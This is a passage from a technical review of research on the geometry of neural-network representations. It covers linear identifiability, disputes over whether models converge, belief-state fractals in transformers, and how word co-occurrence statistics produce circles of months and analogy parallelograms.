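The experiments were consistent with this. In networks trained on points in a plane, a linear function fitted on three quadrants predicted positions in the fourth with a median R² of 0.96, compared with 0.97 when fitted on all four. The internal vectors formed a two-dimensional sheet only when the training data contained noise, even though the noise made the networks give more wrong answers. Performance was poor with fewer tasks than coordinates, but transformers did almost perfectly once there were as many tasks as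 coordinates. Johnston and Fusi's networks needed eight or nine tasks for five attributes, perhaps because each answer carried less information without noise.

Vafidis and colleagues suggest that the variety and comprehensiveness of tasks may be the main cause of the convergence Huh and colleagues describe. Their theorem is the best support for the argument from constraints, but it doesn't guarantee a simple shape, because a linear function can recover μ even if the vector contains a lot else. The tetrahedron of four towns would satisfy the theorem, even with its perpendicular directions. The researchers found the flat sheet in trained networks, but the proof doesn't require it.

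### Two models with identical predictions

Language models predict tokens instead of answering a fixed list of questions about hidden attributes. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020), Roeder, Metz and Kingma asked how much one can learn about a model's vectors from its predictions alone.

Let f(x) be the model's final vector for a passage x, and g(y) the vector its output layer uses for token y. Both contain M numbers. The probability of token y is

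p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum covers all tokens y′. For two tokens A and B, the sum cancels when we divide one probability by the other:

ln [p(A|x) / p(B|x)] = f(x)·(g(A) − g(B)).

Suppose another model, with vectors f′ and g′, makes exactly the same predictions. It must give the same ratios, so

f′(x)·(g′(A) − g′(B)) = f(x)·(g(A) − g(B)).

Each pair of tokens provides one such equation. Now choose M pairs, and make the differences g(A) − g(B) the columns of a matrix L and the differences g′(A) − g′(B) the columns of L′. The M equations become

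L′ᵀ f′(x) = Lᵀ f(x).

If the differences point in M independent directions in both models, both matrices have inverses, and

f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ f(x).

The matrix (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ is the same for every passage, so a single linear map turns all of one model's final vectors into the other's.

Roeder and colleagues call the requirement of M independent differences the diversity condition. Meeting it takes at least M + 1 possible outputs. GPT-2 meets it easily, with about 50,000 tokens and vectors of roughly a thousand numbers. This diversity is in the model's possible outputs and has no direct connection with the number of topics or tasks in the training text.

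The theorem covers only the final layer. Consistent with this, the final layers of four sizes of GPT-2 were much closer to being linear transformations of one another than three earlier layers were. In small image models, similarity also rose with the number of training images, though adding images increases both variety and quantity.

### Stretching the calendar

A linear map keeps straight lines straight and doesn't affect what a linear probe can read, but it can greatly change distances. For example, a model's final vectors might place passages about the twelve months on a circle of radius 1. Multiplying the first number in every passage vector by 10 and dividing the first number in every token vector by 10 leaves every product f(x)·g(y) the same, so the predictions don't change. But the circle becomes an ellipse ten times as long as it is wide.

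If January is at the right-hand end of the ellipse, March is 3.7 from February and 5.0 from April, but only 1.7 from November, which has become its nearest neighbour. The CKA between the circle and the ellipse is 0.71. So even two models with identical predictions can differ in which months are close together.

The theorem also barely applies to models trained on different tasks, because they don't make identical predictions. Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a result closer to the diversity hypothesis. They study agents that learn a range of skills, and a network that infers from two successive observations which skill an agent was using. If the skills are distinguishable and their vectors span the space, the network's features match the true state of the environment up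 to a linear map, under several idealized assumptions. An agent that acts as randomly as possible doesn't meet these conditions, because its actions don't reveal its skill.

### Two models with nearly identical predictions

Separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two models' predictions can be arbitrarily close without any linear map relating their representations. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(p/p′) over outcomes drawn from the first model's distribution, where p and p′ are the probabilities that the first and second models assign to each outcome.

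The proof works by rearranging a model's vectors. Suppose there are twelve kinds of passage, each followed by the name of a different month. One model places the vectors for the twelve month tokens around a circle in calendar order, and each passage vector points the same way as the vector for the correct month. Another model scrambles the order of the months around the circle, but each passage vector still points the same way as its own month's vector. Both models always choose the right month.

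If the token vectors are 100 times as long as the passage vectors, both models give the right month a probability above 0.99999 and the months on either side of it on the circle about 0.0000015 each. Only these tiny probabilities depend on which months are neighbours, and they have almost no effect on the training penalty. Lengthening the token vectors further brings the two models' predictions as close together as we like, even though one circle is in calendar order and the other is scrambled.

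Nielsen and colleagues found that image classifiers that performed similarly well could also have quite different representations, apparently for a similar reason. They then defined a stricter distance between models, which compares the logarithms of their probabilities so that very small probabilities count too, and proved that models close by this distance have similar representations. In simulations, wider networks were closer to each other by this distance and had more similar representations.

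The construction depends on each passage having one certain continuation, but ordinary text is rarely so predictable. After "the festival takes place in late", several months are plausible, and training penalizes a model for getting their relative probabilities wrong. Uncertainty in text may therefore help determine the layout of the months, much as noise helped Vafidis and colleagues' networks learn distances. If this is right, contexts with several plausible, related answers should shape a model's geometry more than contexts with only one. This is my inference, and these experiments don't test it in language models.

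### Fractured and entangled representations

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) dispute the belief that representations improve as models grow, a belief they trace partly to Huh and colleagues. They propose that training a network for a specific objective tends to produce a fractured and entangled representation. A representation is fractured if information that belongs together is spread over redundant pieces, and entangled if those pieces interfere with behaviours that should be independent.

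A network that keeps one map for distances and another for compass directions would be fractured in this sense, though it could still answer every question correctly. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that tests on ordinary data largely miss such faults, and that two models can match on all observed data but respond differently to an intervention. For example, if a town moved and we retrained the network on the new distances, its answers about compass directions might not change.

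The hypothesis still allows for a benefit from varied tasks. Johnston and Fusi's networks used ordinary training methods and developed one layout for many questions, at least when the questions shared a simple structure. But the hypothesis makes good performance weaker evidence of an orderly representation. A model that performs many tasks well might have a single orderly representation or a collection of partial ones, and we can't distinguish the two from test scores alone.

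### Do the scores really show convergence?

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić argue that much of the apparent convergence comes from model size. Using too few test inputs inflates CKA most for models with long vectors, and the longest vectors in this comparison had eight times as many numbers as there were pictures. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 40-layer models have 1,600, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score by luck.

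To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and found the best score over all pairs of layers each time. They set a threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceeded, and replaced the real score s with

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or with 0 if this was negative. For example, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.44 if τ is 0.1, but only 0.17 if τ is 0.4.

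They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The distances between nearby items still didn't match across models. The researchers therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the overall geometry. They see this as a refinement, because two models with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbours, but two models with the same neighbours can differ in overall geometry. For example, two maps could both put Lyon near Grenoble but place France differently in relation to Japan.

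Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the trend in CKA. The threshold for the best match over all layers rises with the number of dimensions a model's vectors effectively occupy, which can differ between small and large models. In Meta's LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and the researchers could predict this drop from the features of each model on its own. When they compared fixed layers, either halfway through the models or at the end, the corrected CKA trended in the same direction as the original. They conclude that whether overall geometry converges is still an open question.

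The evidence from shared neighbours is also disputed. Koepke and colleagues found in 2026 that the overlap collapses on larger test sets, and inferred that models share only a coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to using the same number of neighbours for test sets of different sizes. A picture's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1 per cent of a set of 1,000 but the closest 0.01 per cent of a set of 100,000, so models must match in much finer detail to agree on them. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the test set, the overlap stayed nearly stable.

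Even if models do converge on similar representations, that wouldn't prove the representations match reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that agreement between models may partly reflect spurious correlations. For instance, models trained on overlapping web text could represent cities in similar arrangements because they learned from the same uneven coverage of the world.

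## 2024 to 2026: Shapes predicted from the hidden process behind a text

The argument from many tasks establishes what information a network needs but leaves the shape of its representations largely open. Other researchers predict that shape before any training, from the process that generates the text. A reader can rarely be certain of the situation behind a text, so predicting the text well requires tracking how likely each possible situation is. Those probabilities have their own geometry, which a network that tracks them may reproduce.

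### A triangle of beliefs

A hidden Markov process generates text by moving among several hidden states. At each step it outputs a token and either changes state or stays in the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its state before the step. The reader sees the tokens but not the states. A belief state is the list of probabilities that an ideal reader, who knows the rules of the process, would assign to the hidden states after seeing the text so far.

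Most of the experiments use a process called Mess3 with three states and three tokens. Each state is most likely to output a different token, so we can label both the states and the tokens A, B and C. In the standard version, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then outputs the new state's most likely token with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.075.

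Let the row vector η be the current belief, and let the matrix T_x hold the probability of going from each state to each other state while outputting token x. Bayes' rule gives the new belief as

η′ = ηT_x / (ηT_x · 1),

where 1 is a column of ones. The division only makes the new probabilities add up to one.

A reader with no information gives each state a probability of one third. If the first token is A, the belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Suppose the next token is B:

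| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after the first token | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Allowing for a possible move | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Multiplied by the chance of outputting B | 0.0579 | 0.0967 | 0.0085 |
| Divided by their total, 0.163 | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

Three probabilities that add up to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre for complete ignorance. Reading the text "AB" moves a reader's beliefs from the centre most of the way to corner A, then across to near the edge between A and B. Reading "BA" moves them to the mirror image of that point, so the order of the tokens matters.

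Plotting the beliefs for every possible text gives a fractal. Seeing an A moves every point of the triangle into a smaller triangle that reaches into corner A, and the other tokens do the same for their own corners. Each possible next token then shrinks all three smaller triangles toward its own corner, and this repeats at ever finer scales. A network is unlikely to produce such an intricate pattern by accident, so looking for the pattern is a demanding test of the theory.

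### Finding the pattern in a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a four-layer transformer on strings of Mess3 tokens. The residual stream is the vector that passes from layer to layer. They calculated the correct belief for every possible string and fitted a linear function from the network's final 64-number vectors to the three probabilities that make up that belief. The fitted points reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of roughly 0.02 in a probability.

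Several results suggest that this pattern is in the network itself, although a linear fit can sometimes supply a shape that the network lacks, as with the maps of cities. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and a function fitted on 20 per cent of the data worked about as well on the rest. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which string, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, also found the fractal with PCA, which does not use the correct beliefs, so the triangle is the network's main layout for this process.

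Mess3 can't show that the network tracks beliefs rather than just next-token probabilities, though. If the current probability of state A is p, the probability that the next token will be A is 0.114 + 0.659p, and the same formula holds for B and C. The next-token probabilities, which the network has to compute anyway, therefore form a smaller copy of the belief triangle.

Shai and colleagues used another process, RRXOR, to separate the effect of belief states from that of next-token predictions. It outputs two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. For a reader who knows where a group starts, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but a reader who forgets the first bit can't predict the third. RRXOR has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between belief states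 matched distances between the network's internal representations with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The network represented texts differently when they had different implications for later tokens, even if they gave the same prediction for the next one.

This layout appeared only when the researchers joined the vectors from all the layers. They also point to a transformer with hand-set weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Accurate prediction requires the information in the beliefs but not this simple layout, so something in ordinary training must account for the layout.

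The network's design also affects the shape. Piotrowski and colleagues found a different fractal halfway through a one-layer transformer, after attention had combined information from earlier tokens. Attention adds up a separate contribution from each token, whereas Bayes' rule updates the whole belief at each one. The researchers predicted the halfway pattern by modifying the equations for ideal beliefs to account for this difference. The rest of the layer then turned that pattern into the correct one.

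### Several hidden processes at once

Real text depends on many things, such as the topic, the speaker and the time of year, and the number of combinations grows quickly with each one added. Five processes with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 combined states, so a belief about all five together can vary in 242 dimensions. Keeping a separate belief about each process takes only 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions.

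The four towns on a square show when separate beliefs about each variable are enough. Suppose a reader isn't sure which town a text concerns. Let a be the average of the east–west variable under the reader's belief, and b the average of the north–south variable. If the variables are independent under that belief, a and b describe it completely, and all such beliefs fit on the flat square. If the variables may be dependent, describing the belief also requires the average of their product, and with this third number the possible beliefs fill the tetrahedron.

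The third number, the average product, matters when the two attributes are linked. One reader might know that the town is either the north-eastern or the south-western one, with equal chances, while another knows nothing. Both have a = 0 and b = 0, so the square puts them at the same point, but the average product is 1 for the first reader and 0 for the second.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which layout a transformer learns. They ran five small processes in parallel and gave each of the 432 combinations of outputs its own token, so nothing about a token showed that it had five parts.

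The number of dimensions needed to account for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's vectors fell from about 100 at the start of training to 11 by the end. The theory predicted 10 for separate beliefs and 135 for combined ones. The main network's vectors had only 120 numbers, too few for the full combined layout, but networks with 480 gave similar results. When the researchers varied one process at a time, each mainly occupied its own plane, and the five planes were roughly at right angles. The network also arranged its starting vectors for the 432 tokens according to the tokens' five hidden parts.

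This also worked when the processes influenced one another, as long as the beliefs about each process were independent given the tokens. To break that condition, Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones. A reader then doesn't know whether a token is evidence about all five processes or about none, so the beliefs become linked and tracking each process separately loses information. The networks' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With a lot of noise, they later expanded and recovered the lost information, but with 20 per cent noise they stayed close to ten dimensions.

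This is good evidence that training favours simple, separate parts, which the argument from many tasks had to assume. Weight decay can't be the reason, because the networks trained without it. The strength of this preference varies with the network's design. In simple recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time, the drop in dimensions became less distinct as the networks got wider. As with Mess3 alone, each belief corresponded exactly to a set of next-output probabilities, so this experiment can't distinguish between the two.

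### What follows for variety

On this account, the statistics of the training text determine the shape, and more text from the same process should only make it sharper. Farrugia-Roberts (2026) found roughly this in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*. In transformers trained on Mess3 for ten times as long as in the original experiment, the error in the fitted beliefs kept falling. In one trained for 100 times as long, the error eventually rose slightly and began to level off, perhaps because the network was settling on a nearby layout that it could represent exactly. Each batch contained new strings, so longer training also meant more distinct strings.

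Variety should matter when it changes which beliefs are needed to predict the text. If every RRXOR string stopped after two bits, a network would not need to remember whether the first was 0 or 1. It needs to remember that bit when strings continue to the third. Similarly, Mess3 text made up almost entirely of As would keep the reader's belief near one corner of the triangle, giving the network little practice with the rest. Varied text would then help by covering more beliefs and by making the network separate states that narrow text leaves merged. This is an inference from the theory. None of these experiments changed the range of beliefs while keeping the number of tokens fixed.

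The theory also doesn't cover beliefs that never arise in training, as Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) point out in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*. They trained 45 tiny transformers on three contexts, each with its own symbols for a cause and two clues to it. In one context, the networks were never trained to predict the cause from both clues. They still did so fairly well, by representing the symbols similarly in every context and combining the clues in the same way. But their predictions were too cautious when the clues agreed, and their error was about ten times their overall average. Training in other contexts can apparently fill some gaps in coverage, though the researchers didn't vary the number of contexts.

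*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) varies the number of processes from 8 to 1,024, with a million training steps each time. The networks behaved like one of four ideal predictors, some that memorise and others that generalise, depending on the number of processes and the stage of training. The evidence comes from the networks' predictions and attention patterns, so it resembles the earlier work on regression tasks more than a test of the shape of internal representations.

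### Moving around a ring

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) is the closest test of whether the hidden process determines the shape. Gemma 2 2B wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea added one of eight unrelated directions to its internal vectors. The active direction was the hidden state. It stayed the same for about 20 tokens on average, then moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. In a control text, the state changed equally often but could jump to any of the other seven. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on each text.

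To see how the states were arranged, Jerpelea averaged the network's vectors for each one, using only the part of each document before the first change of state because traces of a neighbouring state could create a ring by themselves. In the network trained on the ring text, a circle in the correct order explained 38 per cent of the variance among the eight averages, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the control network, the correct order explained no more than a typical one.

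The effect is modest. Eight points vary in seven dimensions and a circle uses two, so the average over all orderings has to be 2/7, or 29 per cent. The ring also didn't show up in the top two principal components. Still, both networks were trained on the same eight states, and only the rule for moving between them differed. The control text was more varied by a simple count, since any state could follow any other, yet it produced no ring, so the pattern in the variety mattered more here than the amount.

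Beliefs alone don't explain the circle of months. The corners of the belief triangle are equally far apart, and so are the corners of its equivalent for twelve states. A network that recorded only its belief about the month would therefore place December no closer to January than to June. A circle could still appear in a PCA plot if texts often left the reader unsure between neighbouring months, because most beliefs would then lie between neighbouring corners. Jerpelea found such a ring in the ideal reader's beliefs, but stresses that the layout of beliefs is distinct from the layout of the states. Word co-occurrence offers a more direct explanation of the circle.

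### From known processes to natural text

Large language models can form these layouts for processes that were probably not in their training data. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models strings of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden processes, most of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99. Replacing the represented belief with another moved the models' predictions towards those the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

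The high scores are partly due to how much can be inferred from the last few letters. For most kinds of process, the probes did surprisingly well even on strings in which each letter depended on at most the one before. The researchers had also selected processes that were fairly predictable and had distinctive shapes. Broad training may be what allows a model to work out an unfamiliar process from its prompt, but the researchers didn't compare these models with narrowly trained ones.

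Natural text is harder because nobody can write down the process behind it and calculate the shape in advance. Hierarchical grammars are somewhat closer to language, but their rules are still known. The process behind natural text is also enormous. Ten attributes with ten possible values each have ten billion combinations, far more than the 2,304 numbers in a Gemma 2 2B vector. Keeping a separate belief about each attribute would take only 90 dimensions, and Shai and colleagues consider it plausible that large models reduce dimensions in this way. But the attributes of real text are often linked, as a city is to the language its people speak, and separate beliefs can lose those links.

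Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for belief shapes in Gemma 2 9B without knowing the hidden states, and found 13 groups of directions that seemed to form triangles or tetrahedra. If such a shape represents a belief, a point's position within it should predict the next token better than any single direction does. Five groups passed this test on at least one of two sets of examples. One of the five, which appeared to represent grammatical person, also scored highest on a second test, in which Levinson pushed the model's vectors towards different corners and checked the resulting text. But groups assembled at random scored about as well as most of the others on this second test. The grammatical-person group also passed the prediction test only near its corners and not in the middle, where a belief divided between several states should matter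 most. Levinson describes the findings as preliminary.

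## 2025 to 2026: Deriving the shapes from word statistics

The most exact explanation so far for the shapes of months, years and places uses only co-occurrence statistics, which measure how often pairs of words appear near each other. Researchers can calculate a shape and its proportions from these statistics, then compare it with the vectors in a trained model. The explanation started with simple word vectors, where researchers had noticed regular shapes by 2013.

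### What word vectors learn

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) reported that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". The step from "man" to "king" is therefore nearly the same as the step from "woman" to "queen", so the four words roughly form a parallelogram.

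Word2vec is the best-known program for making static word vectors. As it reads a text, it raises the dot product between the vectors of words that appear near each other and lowers it for words paired at random. No step in this procedure involves analogies.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out what a slightly simplified word2vec learns. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which i and j appear near each other. The program approximates a table with the entries

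Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

An entry is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance would predict, 0.67 if they do so twice as often, and −0.67 if half as often. It is always between −2 and 2, and it approximately equals ln(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ) when the words appear together about as often as chance would predict.

Any symmetric table like this is a sum of simple patterns:

Mᵢⱼ = λ₁φ₁(i)φ₁(j) + λ₂φ₂(i)φ₂(j) + …

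Each pattern φ, called an eigenvector, gives every word a number. Its eigenvalue λ measures how much the pattern contributes to the table. If each word's vector has d numbers, the program learns the d patterns with the largest eigenvalues, and the vector for word i is

(√λ₁ φ₁(i), √λ₂ φ₂(i), …, √λ_d φ_d(i)).

The dot products between these vectors then match the table as closely as d numbers per word allow. When training starts from very small vectors, the program learns the patterns one at a time, beginning with the one with the largest eigenvalue. On Wikipedia, the top three patterns corresponded to biography, government and geography.

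The researchers tested several sets of vectors on a standard collection of analogies, using 10,000 words and 200 numbers per word. Word2vec solved 68.0 per cent of the analogies, and the simplified program solved 65.1 per cent. Vectors calculated directly from the table, without training, solved 66.3 per cent. Using the logarithm instead of M lowered the score to 8.4 per cent, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity for pairs that never appear together, and the fit then concentrates on rare pairs. The proof relies on an approximation to word2vec's training penalty and a particular weighting of word pairs, but the scores suggest that these simplifications reduce accuracy only slightly.

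### Why analogies form parallelograms

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explained the parallelograms by assuming that each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and that each attribute independently affects which words appear near that word. In the simplest version, each attribute on which two words match multiplies how often they appear together by 1 + s, and each attribute on which they differ multiplies it by 1 − s.

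Let a be +1 for royal words and −1 for others, and let b be +1 for male words and −1 for female ones. Taking logarithms turns the product of the two effects into a sum, so each attribute gets its own direction. "King", "queen", "man" and "woman" then lie at the corners of a flat rectangle, much like the four towns on a square. Without logarithms, the frequency of a pair relative to chance is

(1 + s₁aa′)(1 + s₂bb′) = 1 + s₁aa′ + s₂bb′ + s₁s₂(ab)(a′b′),

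where a′ and b′ belong to the second word. The last term adds a third direction, proportional to ab, which is the same number that turned the square of towns into a tetrahedron. It also spoils the analogy. In Wikipedia data, vectors based on logarithms (with a small correction for pairs that never meet) did solve analogies better than vectors based on the raw ratios.

Earlier researchers had found that analogies survive even when every direct pairing of the relevant words, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman", is removed. The model explains this too. If there is a word for every combination of d attributes, there are 2ᵈ words, and the eigenvalue for each attribute grows in proportion to that number. Deleting all the pairs that differ only in gender disturbs the table by at most roughly the square root of 2ᵈ. With 12 attributes, there are 4,096 words and the square root is 64.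 When Korchinski and colleagues deleted such pairs from the Wikipedia counts, accuracy barely fell. In their simulations, analogies also survived when they added noise and kept only 15 per cent of the words.

The relation between "king" and "queen" therefore depends on their relations with all the other words connected to royalty or gender, and very little on how often the two appear together.

### Why the months form a circle

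In 2026, Karkada and colleagues extended the approach from yes-or-no attributes to continuous ones, such as the time of year. They assumed that how often two months appear together, relative to chance, depends only on the interval between them, so January and March have the same entry in the table as June and August. This property, which they call translation symmetry, held closely in a Wikipedia corpus of 2.72 billion tokens.

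Let c(g) be the entry for two months g apart. Each row of the table is the previous row moved along by one place. Give month j the number cos(2πj/12), which makes one complete wave over the year, and multiply this pattern by the table. The result for month i is

Σ c(g) cos(2π(i + g)/12) = λ₁ cos(2πi/12), where λ₁ = Σ c(g) cos(2πg/12).

Both sums run over all twelve intervals. The sine terms cancel on the right-hand side because the entries for g months earlier and g months later are equal. Multiplying the wave by the table therefore only rescales it, so the wave is an eigenvector. The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue. Month i therefore has the coordinates √λ₁ cos(2πi/12) and √λ₁ sin(2πi/12), up to a common factor, which place the months in order around a circle.

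Waves that repeat two, three or more times a year are also eigenvectors. Their sizes depend on how quickly co-occurrence falls with the interval. In the Wikipedia data it fell roughly exponentially, as exp(−|Δx|/σ), where Δx is the interval on a scale on which a year has length 2. The size of the nth pair of waves is then

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)).

Suppose the width σ is 1, so that this exponential falls by a factor of about 2.7 over half a year. The variance along each wave is proportional to aₙ²:

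| Waves per year | aₙ² | Share of the total variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.184 | 59% |
| 2 | 0.049 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.022 | 7% |

The first pair has about 3.7 times the variance of the second, so plotting the top two principal components shows a circle. (The formula is for many evenly spaced points. With twelve, the ratio is about 3.5.) If σ were 0.1, the ratio would be about 1.3. The top two components would still form a circle, but it would account for much less of the layout.

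The second pair of waves also explains why the months look like a saddle when plotted in three dimensions. The first two coordinates, x = cos θ and y = sin θ, trace a circle. The third coordinate is the next wave, cos 2θ, which equals x² − y², the equation for a saddle.

The researchers also treated each calendar date, such as "January 1", as a single word. The 365 dates followed the predicted curves, though the theory used no information about individual dates beyond their place in the year.

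### Years, states and linear probes

Years have a beginning and an end, so their waves don't have to join up. Karkada and colleagues derived the waves for this case too. The first rises through most of the period and the second falls and rises again, so together they form an open loop. Faster waves add the ripples. With σ = 1, the first wave has about 2.3 times the variance of the second.

The word vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 followed these curves closely, with kinks around the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that the war years don't co-occur with other years in the usual way. The kinks support the theory because they appear where its central assumption fails.

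US states are unevenly spaced, so the researchers calculated the predicted patterns numerically. They assumed that co-occurrence between the 48 contiguous states falls exponentially with distance, at a rate they chose by eye. The largest predicted patterns changed slowly across the map, and word vectors showed similar patterns. Shorter word vectors reflected the geography more faithfully than longer ones.

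The same theory explains why a linear probe can recover a year or a coordinate from a curved shape. A position x between −1 and 1 is a weighted sum of waves:

x = (2/π) (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …).

A probe can learn these weights. The first sine wave alone explains 61 per cent of the variance in x, the first three explain 83 per cent, and the first ten 94 per cent. For an attribute with one dimension, doubling the number of principal components roughly halves the squared error. For a map, halving the error takes about four times as many components. The researchers tested the one-dimensional prediction on word vectors for 1900 to 2020, and the error fell at about the predicted rate.

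This makes the high probe scores for places in language models less surprising. They can arise from vectors that lie on a strongly curved sheet, and counts of word pairs are enough to produce that sheet.

### Comparing the theory with language models

A language model is much more complicated than word2vec, and its vectors depend on context. Karkada and colleagues therefore compared their predictions with vectors from Gemma 2 2B, using short prompts such as "In the year" followed by a year. The vectors for months formed the predicted circle, and those for years formed the predicted rippling curve. The large-scale patterns for US states also matched well, both in Gemma and in EmbeddingGemma, a model that produces one vector for a whole text.

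The match isn't perfect. Gemma processes years one digit at a time, so it gives 1735, 1835 and 1935 unexpectedly similar vectors. In general, the theory predicted the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes. One reason is that the real table has many negative eigenvalues, while the simplest version of the theory assumes it has none.

The comparison is strong evidence that word statistics are enough to produce these shapes in simple models. The evidence for language models is limited to a resemblance, because the researchers didn't train one on text with different statistics to check whether the shape changed as predicted. Language models may also develop similar shapes for other reasons, such as tracking beliefs about hidden states.

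### A circle of months without any pairs of months

The role of variety is clearest in an experiment by Karkada and colleagues. They deleted the evidence that seemed to produce the circle by setting every month-with-month entry in the table to 0, as if months appeared together exactly as often as chance would predict. They then calculated a vector of 1,000 numbers for each of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors nearly reproduced the deleted entries.

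The information came from other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" does the opposite. Suppose each word i has a favourite time of year, tᵢ, and its frequency at time t is

P(i | t) = Pᵢ (1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is highest at 0 and averages to 0 over the year. If two words depend on each other only through the season, then averaging over the year gives

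Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)),

where K(Δ) is the average of g(u)g(u + Δ) over the year. Translation symmetry now follows from the shared season, and it applies to every seasonal word as well as the months.

The eigenvalues for the seasonal waves, and the gaps between them, grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. But deleting the month pairs always changes the same 144 entries. For example, suppose g is a cosine wave with height 0.5 and the other seasonal words are spread evenly over the year. The entries are then approximately 0.125 cos(2π(tᵢ − tⱼ)), with time measured in years, and we can calculate the effect of the deletion:

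| Other seasonal words | Eigenvalue of the yearly wave | Size of the change from deleting month pairs | Radius of the months' circle compared with other seasonal words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 108 | 7.5 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 1,188 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The deletion destroys the circle if there are no other seasonal words. With about a hundred, it shrinks the circle by 9 per cent, and with more than a thousand it has almost no effect. This example has no noise, so even a few other seasonal words preserve the order of the months. Real text contains many unrelated patterns, and larger eigenvalue gaps help keep the seasonal pattern separate from them.

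The vectors must also have few dimensions compared with the size of the vocabulary. In the idealized theory, vectors with enough dimensions to fit every entry would reproduce the zeros for the month pairs. Vectors with fewer dimensions can keep only the largest patterns, which come from the vocabulary as a whole.

To test the explanation, the researchers calculated vectors from much smaller tables. After they deleted the month pairs, a table of the twelve months and ten seasonal words was enough to restore the circle. When they used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead of the seasonal words, the months came out in no clear order. With up to 100 strongly seasonal words, the error in the reconstructed circle fell in proportion to 1/√H, where H is the number of seasonal words, so using four times as many halved the error. Random words also helped, but less. The researchers had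 chosen the 100 words by how strongly their vectors lined up with those of the months, so it isn't surprising that these words helped most, and the comparison with number words is more informative.

### How much this says about variety

This is the best available account of how varied contexts could make a shape more robust. If months appear alongside weather, sports, harvests and holidays, each subject provides separate evidence about the calendar. The account also explains why the kind of variety matters. Adding number words makes the vocabulary more varied but doesn't help, because those words aren't connected to the season. Similarly, Johnston and Fusi's grid questions produced no simple layout.

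The theory separates the effects of variety and quantity more cleanly than most experiments do. Copying a whole corpus ten times doesn't change the relative frequencies, so the predicted vectors stay the same. Adding new text from the same sources makes the frequency estimates more accurate, but it changes the underlying shape only if the frequencies themselves change.

However, the theory doesn't imply that variety is always necessary. A corpus of only monthly tables could also produce a circle if nearby months appeared together more often than distant ones. Varied contexts matter most when this direct evidence is missing or noisy.

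The experiments also don't show what happens as a training corpus becomes more varied. Karkada and colleagues used one collection of Wikipedia articles and changed its table of counts or the words included in the table. They didn't train models on increasingly varied corpora with the same number of tokens. Their experiments also don't test whether real corpora differ enough in their seasonal or geographic vocabulary to change a language model's geometry.

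### A shape without varied data

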